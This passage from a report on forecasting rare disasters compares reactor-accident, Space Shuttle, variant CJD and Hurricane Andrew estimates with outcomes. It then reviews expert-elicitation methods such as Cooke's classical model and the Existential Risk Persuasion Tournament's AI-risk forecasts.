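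Even if the long record is reliable, it only sets an upper bound on natural risks that our ancestors also faced. Nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945, and by the rule of three, 81 years without extinction are consistent with a yearly risk as high as 3.7%, more than 2,000 times the upper bound for natural causes.

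## How have such estimates fared when events put them to the test?

Four well-known forecasts of nuclear reactor accidents, Space Shuttle losses, deaths from variant CJD and the cost of Hurricane Andrew missed by between about a fifth and a factor of more than 1,000. The worst came from managers who set aside a base rate, and the best from a parameter chain that modellers ran a few hours after the hurricane struck. These four forecasts can be compared directly with the outcomes they were about, whereas Joplin could test only part of the Chicago model because it was a different tornado in a different city.

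### Nuclear reactors

In 1957 the United States had almost no experience of commercial nuclear power, so its Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to estimate the consequences of an accident from theory. The AEC's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740) assumed the worst possible accident at a typical reactor with a thermal power of 500 megawatts. The hypothetical reactor was 30 miles upwind of a major city, according to Nuclear Monitor (2007), a campaigners' newsletter. WASH-740 estimated that the accident would cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage.

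The AEC had little more than a poll of experts on which to base the probability. The experts put it at around one in a million per reactor-year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The AEC admitted that nobody knew the true figure or ever would.

The estimate of 3,400 deaths was meant as an upper bound, but it applied only to a reactor of the size the analysts had assumed. By the mid-1960s, power reactors were larger and contained more radioactive material. An update in 1965, about eight years after the original estimate, raised the toll to 45,000 deaths, 13 times as many, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*.

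The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated the probabilities of reactor accidents as well as their consequences. A team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent three years and about $4 million on it. They used fault trees to estimate how often a reactor's core would melt, and they estimated deaths using 140,000 combinations of the amount of radioactivity released, the weather and the number of people exposed.

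| Event | Chance per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| Core melt | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10 or more early deaths | 1 in 3 million |
| 100 or more early deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100 million |
| 3,300 early deaths, the highest toll calculated | About 1 in a billion |

By these figures, only about one core melt in 150 would kill ten or more people within the first year or so. The team counted later cancers separately, estimating that an accident with a one in a million chance would cause about 170 a year for a few decades, or several thousand altogether. They thought their probabilities could be off by a factor of five either way, and their consequences by a factor of four.

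The operating record was too short to confirm or refute the study's estimate for core melts. American commercial reactors of the relevant types had run for about 200 reactor-years without one. By the rule of three, that is consistent with a rate as high as 1 in 67 per reactor-year, 300 times the study's estimate.

The main challenge came from a review group that the NRC appointed, which included both critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, thought the method was sound but the error bounds were in general "greatly understated", though they could not say by how much. They blamed thin data, faulty statistics and poor treatment of common-cause failures, in which one event disables several systems at once. They also doubted that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human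 error added as little to the risk as the study claimed.

Lewis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low. Some of the study's assumptions were too cautious, such as giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident. An industry reply, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, argued that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high. But it also found the error bars 13 times too small, and so agreed with Lewis and colleagues that the study was overconfident.

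In March 1979, six months after the review, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Chernobyl followed in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) counts these as three accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or 1 in 5,000. That is four times the predicted rate and just inside the stated factor of five. But three reactors melted at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents gives five in 15,000, or 1 in 3,000, which is outside the range.

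The comparison is also somewhat unfair because the study covered only American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl was a very different Soviet design. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years with one core melt. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one in 4,000 reactor-years would be about 18%, so the American record is compatible with the forecast. If the forecast applied to every reactor in the world, the chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would be only about 4%.

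The causes of the accidents are better evidence about what went wrong. At Three Mile Island, the control room lacked instruments that would have shown the operators what was happening, a factor the study had left out. At Chernobyl, operators took dangerous actions of a kind that risk analyses did not then cover. Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a known risk, and acknowledge that some would dispute even that. On their count, known risks have caused one core-melt accident in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the prediction of 1 in 20,000. The study was therefore roughly right about the kinds of accident it listed, but its total was too low because it left others out.

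The deaths are harder to compare. Radiation caused no early deaths at Three Mile Island or Fukushima, and about 30 people died at Chernobyl in or soon after the explosion. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments, projected up to 4,000 eventual cancer deaths among the most exposed people. At Fukushima, the authorities attribute more than 2,000 deaths to the evacuation and its after-effects. The NRC team had modelled evacuation as a way to move people out of the radioactivity's path, and its main results do not include deaths from the evacuation itself.

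The low early death tolls in the three accidents do not test the high estimates of 3,300, 3,400 or 45,000 deaths. By the study's own figures, most core melts would kill nobody in the short term, so low tolls would be expected whether or not its worst case was correct.

### The Space Shuttle

Losing a Space Shuttle would almost certainly kill the whole crew, so the severity of a loss was never in much doubt, but its frequency was disputed. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the breakup of Challenger in January 1986. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

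NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. The table compares that record with estimates made before and after the accidents.

| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA managers, before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| Engineers, before Challenger | 1 in 100 | 1.4 |
| Consultants, just after Challenger | 1 in 78 | 1.7 |
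| NASA assessment, 1998 | 1 in 234 | 0.6 |
| NASA assessment, 2009 | 1 in 85 | 1.6 |
| Actual record | 1 in 68 | 2 |

The chance of losing two or more shuttles would have been about one in a million if the managers had been right, and 39% at the engineers' rate. The managers' figure is in some doubt, because a NASA official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* gave the estimate from before Challenger as 1 in 10,000, which is still about 150 times too low.

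NASA had a usable base rate at the time. A safety officer had looked at nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that great care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. The Shuttle had two solid boosters, so even a failure rate of 1 in 100 per rocket meant losing about one flight in 50. Over 135 flights, a booster failure destroyed one Shuttle. The base rate was perhaps a little pessimistic, though one failure is too few to be sure.

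Managers rejected this reference class because the earlier rockets had carried no people. The Shuttle did, so they argued that its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". As Feynman pointed out, it is unclear whether this meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, reports that an early risk study found a failure rate of about 1 in 40 for solid boosters, which NASA likewise replaced with an assumed rate of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. A crewed spacecraft might well be safer than the average rocket, but NASA was wrong to assume that it was 25 to 250 times safer without evidence for so large a difference.

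The Shuttle's early record was also little help in choosing between the estimates. The Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before the Challenger disaster. At the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of such a run is 79%, nearly as high as under the managers' figure. The near-failures were far more informative. On several flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. In one case it had burned a third of the way through the ring's radius, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all.

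The 2009 Space Shuttle risk assessment seems to match the record well, which is a useful check on the model but doesn't show that the method could have predicted the losses. In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues gave a 90% interval of 1 in 59 to 1 in 123 for the risk of loss per flight, and noted that it agreed with the 2 losses in 129 flights up to then. But they built the model after both accidents, knowing what had caused them. They were also estimating the risk of the improved Shuttle of 2009, whereas the record includes many flights of the older, more dangerous version.

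*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used the later model to estimate the risk of earlier flights. Orr (2015) reports that the estimated chance of disaster was 1 in 12 for the first flight in 1981 and 1 in 90 near the end of the programme. The risk hardly changed over the first 25 flights, and fell substantially only after the two accidents had shown NASA what to fix. If each of the 24 flights before the Challenger accident had a 1 in 12 chance of disaster, the chance that all would return safely was about 12%, so either NASA had been lucky or the hindsight estimate is somewhat too high.

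Benjamin and colleagues estimated what a thorough analysis could have found before Challenger by removing from this model what engineers had learned from the two accidents. The real risk was about five times what such an analysis would have predicted. This suggests that honest analysts in 1986 would still have missed important dangers, but would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about five instead of thousands.

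Changes to the Shuttle could also make a good estimate obsolete. A 1998 assessment put the risk at 1 in 234. Late that year, to comply with a government directive, NASA began flying external fuel tanks whose insulating foam had been applied without Freon. More debris then hit the Shuttle during launch, and Benjamin and colleagues estimated that this raised the total risk by about 80%. Just over four years after the change, foam from the tank fatally damaged Columbia's wing.

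### Variant CJD

An estimate can be wrong because it relies on the wrong reference class. This happened with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", which spread through British cattle in the 1980s. In 1989 the Southwood Working Party, a panel that advised the government, judged the risk to humans to be remote. It relied partly on a comparison with scrapie, a similar brain disease of sheep that had been common in Britain for more than 200 years without any known human cases. But in March 1996 the government announced that ten people had a new form of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that BSE was the most likely cause.

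Forecasters then had to estimate how many people would die of the new disease, variant CJD. No test could detect it before symptoms appeared, so they could not count the people infected. They instead worked backwards from the deaths so far, using an assumed incubation period, the time between infection and illness. The result depended mostly on this parameter. Suppose 70 people have died. If the incubation period is short enough for half of all victims to have died already, the final toll will be 140. If it is so long that only one victim in 1,000 has died, the final toll will be 70,000.

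Ghani, Ferguson and colleagues (2000), in *Predicted vCJD mortality in Great Britain*, tried a wide range of values for their model's parameters and kept the combinations that fitted the deaths to date. These combinations gave total deaths of anywhere from 63 to 136,000. The highest totals required incubation periods of many decades. Such periods were conceivable because kuru, a related disease in Papua New Guinea, had taken 40 years or more to appear in some people.

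The range narrowed over the next three years, though not smoothly. D'Aignaux, Cousens and Smith concluded in *Predictability of the UK Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic* (2001) that at most several thousand people would fall ill. Millions might be infected, but only if the incubation period was so long that most of them would die of something else. Ferguson, Ghani and colleagues (2002) still gave a range of 50 to 50,000 future deaths from BSE in cattle alone, and the upper figure could rise to 150,000 if BSE had also infected sheep.

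Annual vCJD deaths in the UK peaked at 28 in 2000 and fell to 17 in 2002, when a large epidemic with a long incubation period should still have been growing. In *Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK*, Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues (2003) fitted their model to the 121 deaths up to the end of 2002 and predicted another 40, with a 95% interval of 9 to 540. Adding evidence from a survey of stored appendix tissue raised the best estimate to 100 and widened the interval to 10 to 2,600.

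The National CJD Research and Surveillance Unit has recorded 178 deaths in the United Kingdom, 57 of them after 2002. That is close to the best estimate of 40 and well within both intervals, although a few of the 57 caught the disease from blood transfusions, which the model did not cover. The toll may not be final. A survey of appendixes published in 2013 suggested that about one Briton in 2,000 carries the abnormal protein that causes the disease, though most of them may never become ill.

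The range estimated in 2000, from 63 to 136,000 deaths, also contained the eventual toll, but it was too wide to be much use. A health service could not have planned for both extremes, and the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, about 2,900, was 16 times too high. The range was still a fair summary of the evidence from deaths up to then, because narrowing it would have required an assumption about the incubation period that nobody could yet justify.

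### Hurricane Andrew

Hurricane Andrew came ashore south of Miami on 24 August 1992. Within hours, Applied Insurance Research (AIR), a small company that Karen Clark had founded five years earlier, used a computer model to estimate insured losses at around $13 billion. Few of its clients believed the estimate. In Insurance Journal's *30 Years After Hurricane Andrew, Karen Clark Affirmed Her Models* (2022), Clark recalls that one client bet her that losses would not exceed $6 billion. The final insured loss was about $15.5 billion, so AIR's estimate was about 16% too low and the client's limit about 61% too low.

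Insurers had based their expectations on past losses. Before Hurricane Andrew, people in the industry thought the worst case was about $7 billion, according to Business Insurance. Verisk's *Twenty-Five Years After Hurricane Andrew, AIR Analyzes the Impact* notes that no major hurricane had hit Florida for 17 years. By the rule of three, a gap that long is consistent with a yearly chance as high as about 18%, so it was poor evidence that such storms were rare.

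The insurers' larger mistake was underestimating their exposure. According to Insurance Post's *If Hurricane Andrew II hit Miami today*, many estimated their possible hurricane losses from the premiums they collected, while catastrophe models used the value of the property. Builders had put up many homes around Miami, and insurers had not kept track of how much more they now stood to lose. *Hurricane Andrew’s Message to Insurers* (Clark, 1992) explains this by comparing Andrew with Hurricane Hugo, which struck South Carolina in 1989. The two storms had almost the same maximum wind speed, but the Miami area had nearly four times the population of Charleston.

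A very short parameter chain would have shown the danger. Hugo had cost insurers about $4 billion. Multiplying by four for the larger population gives $16 billion, which is close to Andrew's cost. Some of that match is luck, since the calculation ignores differences in storm size and building quality, as well as the damage Hugo did outside Charleston. But it uses only information that insurers had before Andrew, and the result is more than twice their supposed worst case.

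AIR's success tested only its model's estimate of severity for a known storm, because the modellers already knew where the storm had struck and how strong it seemed to be. It did not test the model's estimate of how often such storms occur, which insurers also need to set premiums.

Accounts also differ on whether $13 billion was the top of AIR's forecast range. Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) reports that AIR estimated losses "could exceed" $13 billion, but Churney and Ma (2012), writing for AIR, say losses "could reach as high as" that figure. If $13 billion was the top of the range, the actual loss exceeded it. One possible reason is that the wind speed was underestimated. Clark described Andrew in 1992 as a Category 4 hurricane, and meteorologists did not upgrade it to Category 5, the strongest class, until ten years later.

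At least 11 insurers became insolvent after Andrew, and the industry soon adopted catastrophe models. Clark later worried that insurers had come to trust them too much. *Are Insurers Prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (PropertyCasualty360, 2016) says that the "probable maximum losses" insurers take from standard models give a false sense of security, much as past losses had in 1992. Clark had by then founded another company, which promoted a newer method, so she had a commercial interest in the criticism. Her warning is still reasonable, because a probable maximum loss is only a level that losses should rarely exceed according to the model, such as once in 100 years.

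### Comparing the errors

The four cases had different weak links, and events exposed them at very different speeds.

| Forecast | Weakest link | Did the stated range contain the outcome? | Time until events or new data exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study, core melts | Human errors missing from the model | Yes by accidents, no by reactors | 4 years |
| NASA managers, Shuttle losses | Failure rate chosen without evidence | No range given | Nearly 5 years, or 25 flights |
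| Variant CJD, 2000 | Incubation period | Yes, but the range covered a factor of 2,000 | About 3 years |
| Insurers before Andrew | Value of exposed property | No, the loss was twice the supposed worst case | Not until the disaster itself |

Variant CJD forecasts improved quickly because every year brought new deaths, whose number depended directly on the uncertain parameter. Core melts are so rare that reactor analysts had only one accident to learn from in the first decade after the study. Insurers could have corrected their exposure figures at any time by checking how much property they covered, but most had no reason to until the claims arrived. The parts of an estimate for an unprecedented disaster are therefore worth checking separately, since data on one of them may be available long before the disaster happens.

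A very wide range is more likely to contain the outcome. The variant CJD range from 2000 contained it, whereas the reactor study's much narrower range for core melts did so only under the more favourable way of counting them. Experts tend to make their intervals too narrow, as Lewis and colleagues suspected the reactor team had done. However, four cases are far too few to measure calibration, and two of the forecasts had no interval.

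The cases do not show that either parameter chains or base rates are generally better. In Florida, a parameter chain gave a better estimate than the loss record because the amount of property had changed. For the Shuttle, the record of earlier rockets gave a much better estimate than the managers' judgement. With BSE, two centuries of experience with sheep suggested almost no human deaths, while the first models allowed for more than 100,000. The actual toll of 178 was far closer to the estimate based on sheep, but a planner who relied on that estimate would have seen no reason to protect people.

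### Forecasts that lead to prevention

A forecast can become wrong because people act on it. The Reactor Safety Study found that a fault involving check valves, which let water flow in only one direction, was the largest contributor to the risk of a core melt in one type of reactor. When Lewis and colleagues reviewed the study three years later, the problem had already been addressed in those reactors. If the reactors then ran for decades without such an accident, that would not show that the original estimate had been too high.

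Suppose analysts forecast that an epidemic will kill 1,000 people, the government acts on the warning, and ten people die. The forecast may have been right, with the government's measures preventing 99% of the deaths, or it may have been 100 times too high, with the measures achieving nothing. To tell which, we would need to know what happened in a similar place that took no action, or have separate evidence of how well the measures worked.

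Jones describes an analysis that put the chance of success for Apollo, NASA's Moon programme, at less than 5%. NASA then landed six crews on the Moon and brought them all home. At 5% per mission, six successes in seven attempts would be almost impossible. Apollo is a difficult example because either the estimate was far too low or NASA had greatly improved the odds. Jones attributes much of the programme's success to the engineers' awareness of the danger, especially after a launch-pad fire killed three astronauts in 1967.

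NASA instead came to believe that calculations of this kind were too pessimistic. Its administrator feared that such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the risk analysis. Jones argues that this led directly to the Shuttle's dangerous design. That may overstate the effect of one decision, since the Shuttle was also short of money and political support, but treating the Apollo forecast as a simple failure made it easier to ignore the next warning.

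Some forecasts avoid this problem because they come too late to change the outcome. AIR made its estimate for Andrew after the storm had destroyed the houses. By 2000, most of the people who would die of variant CJD had already eaten infected beef, because Britain had banned the riskiest cattle tissues from food in 1989 and tightened the rules in 1996. These two cases are therefore cleaner tests than the reactor study or Apollo.

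### A biased sample of forecasts

People remember these cases because something went badly wrong or someone was proved dramatically right. Suppose 80 of 100 forecasts are good, and later writers remember only five of those but 15 of the 20 bad ones. Three-quarters of the remembered forecasts would be bad, compared with a fifth of all the forecasts. Selective memory can also make forecasts look better than they were. Hurricane Andrew is famous partly because it made the reputation of catastrophe modelling, and the companies that sell the models benefit from retelling the story.

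A fairer test would check every forecast of a certain type. Benjamin and colleagues come a little closer to this with several families of rocket that have launched often enough to compare early and later failure rates. They estimate the ratio of the total risk at the start to the part that engineers already understood. The ratio was about ten for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, about three for the American Atlas, and close to one for the Delta. The Delta's designers had started from an older rocket, the Thor, which failed in five of its first ten launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

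The total risk typically halved after about 40 flights as engineers found and fixed the causes of failures. These figures are a better guide to the size of unknown risks than the Shuttle alone, and they suggest allowing much more for such risks in a new design than in one based on familiar parts. But Benjamin and colleagues also chose programmes with a history of catastrophic accidents or near misses, so a margin based on their figures may be too large for technology in general.

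## How far can expert judgement supply the missing numbers?

When analysts have neither measurements nor a usable base rate for a parameter, they usually ask specialists. Expert elicitation is a structured way to get numerical estimates from them, along with their uncertainty. Most specialists who have taken calibration tests did badly. Combining several specialists' estimates helps, and giving more weight to those who do well on test questions probably helps a little more. But there is almost no evidence on whether specialists who do well on these tests also make better estimates about events that have never happened.

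Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, say expert judgement is best suited to quantities that can be measured in theory but not in practice, such as the toxicity of a new substance to humans. It isn't needed for the speed of light, which can be measured, and no one has relevant expertise on the behaviour of a god. They add that predictive expertise may not exist if an outcome depends heavily on how people behave. Specialists are therefore more likely to be useful for estimating the fatality rate in a flood than for predicting whether an attacker would cause one.

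### Delphi, IDEA and Sheffield

Suppose the engineers at the hypothetical dam ask five specialists what share of the townspeople would fail to leave if the dam broke at night.

In the Delphi method, specialists answer separately and usually anonymously. A coordinator sends everyone all the answers and reasons, and the specialists revise their estimates over several rounds. If they still disagree, the coordinator can average their final estimates. Researchers have used Delphi on many subjects, including AI and ransomware.

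In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each specialist studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a probability that the range contains the truth. The group then compares and discusses the answers, without aiming for agreement. This often reveals that people had read the question differently. Everyone then makes a second private estimate, and the coordinator averages these.

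The Sheffield framework ends with a single distribution that the whole group accepts. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes the steps. The specialists first practise on a toy problem and declare their expertise and any vested interests. Each then gives a minimum, maximum, median and two quartiles, and the facilitator fits a curve to each set of numbers. The group discusses the curves. If the members can't agree, the facilitator asks what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the discussion, which a specialist can answer without giving up their own view.

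Discussion lets specialists correct each other's mistakes, but a confident or senior member can sway the whole group towards a worse estimate. None of the three procedures requires a check on whether the specialists are good at this kind of estimate.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model adds such a check. Besides the questions of interest, each expert answers about ten seed questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each question, the expert gives a median and the 5th and 95th percentiles, which form a 90% interval.

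Suppose an expert gives 90% intervals for ten quantities, and only five of the intervals contain the true value. Colson and Cooke calculate that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a chance of about 0.002 of missing five or more. The chance of missing three or more is 0.07, so three misses could easily be bad luck.

The calibration score itself uses more detail than a count of hits and misses. The three percentiles divide the possible values into four bins, and the analyst counts how many true values fall in each. The "actual" column below shows one way the expert could have got five hits and five misses.

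| Bin | Expected share | Expected number | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 5% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5th percentile to median | 45% | 4.5 | 2 |
| Median to 95th percentile | 45% | 4.5 | 3 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 5% | 0.5 | 4 |

*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) gives the formulas. For *N* questions with expected shares *p* and actual shares *s*, the analyst calculates *T* = 2*N* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), which is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. Here *T* is 12.3. The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least that large, under a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. For this expert it is about 0.006. That differs from 0.002 because the formula also depends on where the values fell, and because the chi-squared distribution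 is only a rough approximation for ten questions.

Calibration alone would reward an expert who gave very wide intervals, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. If a bin has probability *p* and covers a fraction *r* of this range, the score for the question is Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*), summed over the bins. The analyst then averages the scores over all the questions. Narrow intervals score highly because they put a lot of probability into a small part of the range.

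An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information. The table compares the expert above with a more cautious colleague, assuming a typical question has a range of 0 to 1,000.

| | Overconfident expert | Cautious expert |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four bins | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 5, 4, 1 |
| Calibration score | 0.006 | 0.68 |
| Typical percentiles (5th, median, 95th) | 400, 450, 500 | 250, 450, 650 |
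| Information score | 1.76 | 0.55 |
| Calibration × information | 0.011 | 0.38 |
| Weight | 3% | 97% |

The overconfident expert's information score is three times as high, but their calibration score is about 100 times lower, and that difference decides the result. Calibration typically has the larger effect because, within a study, information scores vary by a factor of about three and calibration scores by several orders of magnitude.

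In the last step, the analyst gives no weight to experts who score below a cut-off. To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries several, scores each resulting combination of experts as if it were one more expert, and keeps the cut-off whose combination scores best. The final answer is the weighted average of the remaining experts' probability distributions.

Colson and Cooke describe a study of the damage to the Great Lakes from invasive species brought by ships. Nine experts answered 13 seed questions. Their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 to about two in a billion, and only two experts received any weight in the weighted combination. That combination had a calibration score of 0.93, compared with 0.04 for a simple average of all nine. The two combinations gave similar medians, but the simple average had 90% intervals about a third wider. The weighted combination gave a median loss to sport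 fishing of $106 million a year, with a 5% chance that the loss exceeded $800 million.

### How well calibrated experts are

The overconfident expert in the example is about average. Colson and Cooke found that only 87 of 320 experts in 33 studies scored above 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. More than half scored below 0.005, and about a third below 0.0001. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) extended the count to 49 studies, in which 133 of 516 experts scored above 0.05.

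A very low score means that an expert's intervals were too narrow or that the estimates were consistently too high or too low. Overly wide intervals can't explain it, because an expert whose intervals contained all ten true values, split evenly around the medians, would still score 0.55.

Credentials don't identify the better experts. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts rated each other. The ratings correlated with years of experience and publication records but not with performance on the questions. Most panels did include an expert who performed well. About 80% of the 33 studies had at least one expert who scored above 0.05, and about two-thirds had two or more.

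Calleo gives a reason to think the scores are somewhat too harsh. The chi-squared formula assumes that seed questions are independent, but analysts often ask about the same quantity in several regions or years. A single unexpected crash in oil prices may then cause an expert to miss five related questions. In simulations with strongly related questions, the standard test wrongly rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts instead of the intended 5%. In three real studies, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 seed questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. A correction of that size would let some borderline experts pass, but probably not the third of experts who scored below 0.0001.

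### Whether performance weights help

Cooke's weights look very good on the questions used to set them. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that the weighted combination beat a simple average in 32 of 33 studies. Its score, calculated as calibration times information, was 3.4 times as high on average.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis (2022)* objects that comparisons of this kind test the weights on the same questions used to set them, and judge the result by the formula the weights were designed to maximise.

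Colson and Cooke used cross-validation to answer the first objection. They calculated the weights from 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. The weighted combination still performed better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in 1,000 if the two methods were equally good. But its average advantage fell from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4. Cooke and colleagues found that it performed better in 42 of the 49 studies in the larger set.

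The second objection is harder to dismiss, because the weighted combinations win in cross-validation by having narrower intervals, not better calibration. Their mean calibration score on the test questions was 0.43, lower than the 0.54 for the simple averages. An economist who wants a usable range might accept the lower calibration, but a planner worried about the worst case might prefer the wider intervals. Another team's cross-validation gives weighting some support on a different measure. The weighted combination's median was closer to the truth than the simple average's in 74% of 75 million test predictions, though these predictions overlap heavily and came from only 62 studies.

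An earlier test by Robert Clemen was less favourable. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights, and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke replied that this test is biased, and Colson and Cooke repeat the argument with a coin. One expert says the chance of heads is 80% and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and the combined forecast is correctly 50%. If one tail is removed, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, so the combined forecast gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%. The example uses a simpler kind of weight than Cooke's, but the same thing can happen whenever a single question has a large effect on the weights.

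That reply also concedes that single questions can matter a great deal, and critics argue that ten seed questions are too few. Williams and colleagues cite Bolger and Rowe's calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration between experts would take 1,546 judgements. Cooke and colleagues answer by testing whether chance alone could explain the differences between experts. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times to create imaginary experts who differed only by chance. If real experts also differed only by chance, the real panel's average calibration score should beat 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

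This is strong evidence that some experts are better than others, but it doesn't show that 10 or 15 questions are enough to identify the better ones. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight from at least one set, and for seven of them that weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on the set. They conclude that cross-validation supports the method in general but not the weights in any particular study.

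Other procedures may do as well as Cooke's method. Williams and colleagues compared it with a simple average and the Sheffield framework in planning a trial of a test for motor neurone disease. All three beat the individual experts, and Sheffield did best. The comparison used a single panel, so it is much weaker evidence than the 49 studies, but those studies did not compare Cooke's weights with a structured discussion.

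### From seed questions to unseen events

Seed questions have to be about things somebody has measured. For the dam, they might be about how many people left before past floods, or how many died in them, but the target question is about a night-time breach above a town where no dam has ever failed.

Researchers have hardly ever been able to check whether skill at seed questions carries over to the main questions. Colson and Cooke report that the true answers to the main questions later became available in only two of 45 older studies, and in none of the 33 newer ones. The cross-validation results therefore show only that performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others. There is also evidence that skill doesn't carry over very far. Experts do no better than other people on general-knowledge questions, and their results on those questions don't predict how well they do in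 their own field.

The scoring is also weak for severity estimates because it records which bin the true value fell in, but not how far outside the interval it was. An expert whose 95th percentile is 200 deaths gets the same calibration score whether the toll is 201 or 20,000. Even an expert whose 95th percentiles are exactly right may have no idea about the worst 1% of cases, because 10 or 15 questions contain almost no information about them. Good calibration on seed questions is therefore a much better reason to trust an expert's ordinary range than their upper limit.

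### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the extreme version of this problem. Feedback on forecasts of human extinction comes too slowly to be useful, and short-term questions that could stand in for these forecasts are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get around this with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions about politics and economics, and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

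The participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their numbers. The organisers gave prizes for persuasive explanations. Because they could not wait until 2100 to score the long-term forecasts, they used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will say. Hadshar gives the median forecasts for AI, in which a "catastrophe" kills more than 10% of humanity within five years and "extinction" includes any fall in the population to below 5,000.

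| AI-caused event | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, even though both had an incentive to share their best arguments.

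A survey after the tournament suggests that the two groups disagreed mostly about what powerful AI would do, and only a little about how soon it would arrive. Among those who answered, the median chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for experts, a ratio of about nine. When the organisers told them to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070, the medians rose to 1% and 6%, still a ratio of six. In the teams' write-ups, sceptics argued that people in very remote places would be difficult to kill, while others pointed to many possible mechanisms, such as biological weapons.

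In both groups, people with higher reciprocal scores, who were better at predicting others' forecasts, tended to give lower risks. Hadshar notes, however, that superforecasters scored higher than the other group only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom already knew each other and had discussed forecasts at length. A high score may therefore reflect familiarity with the group more than insight into extinction risk.

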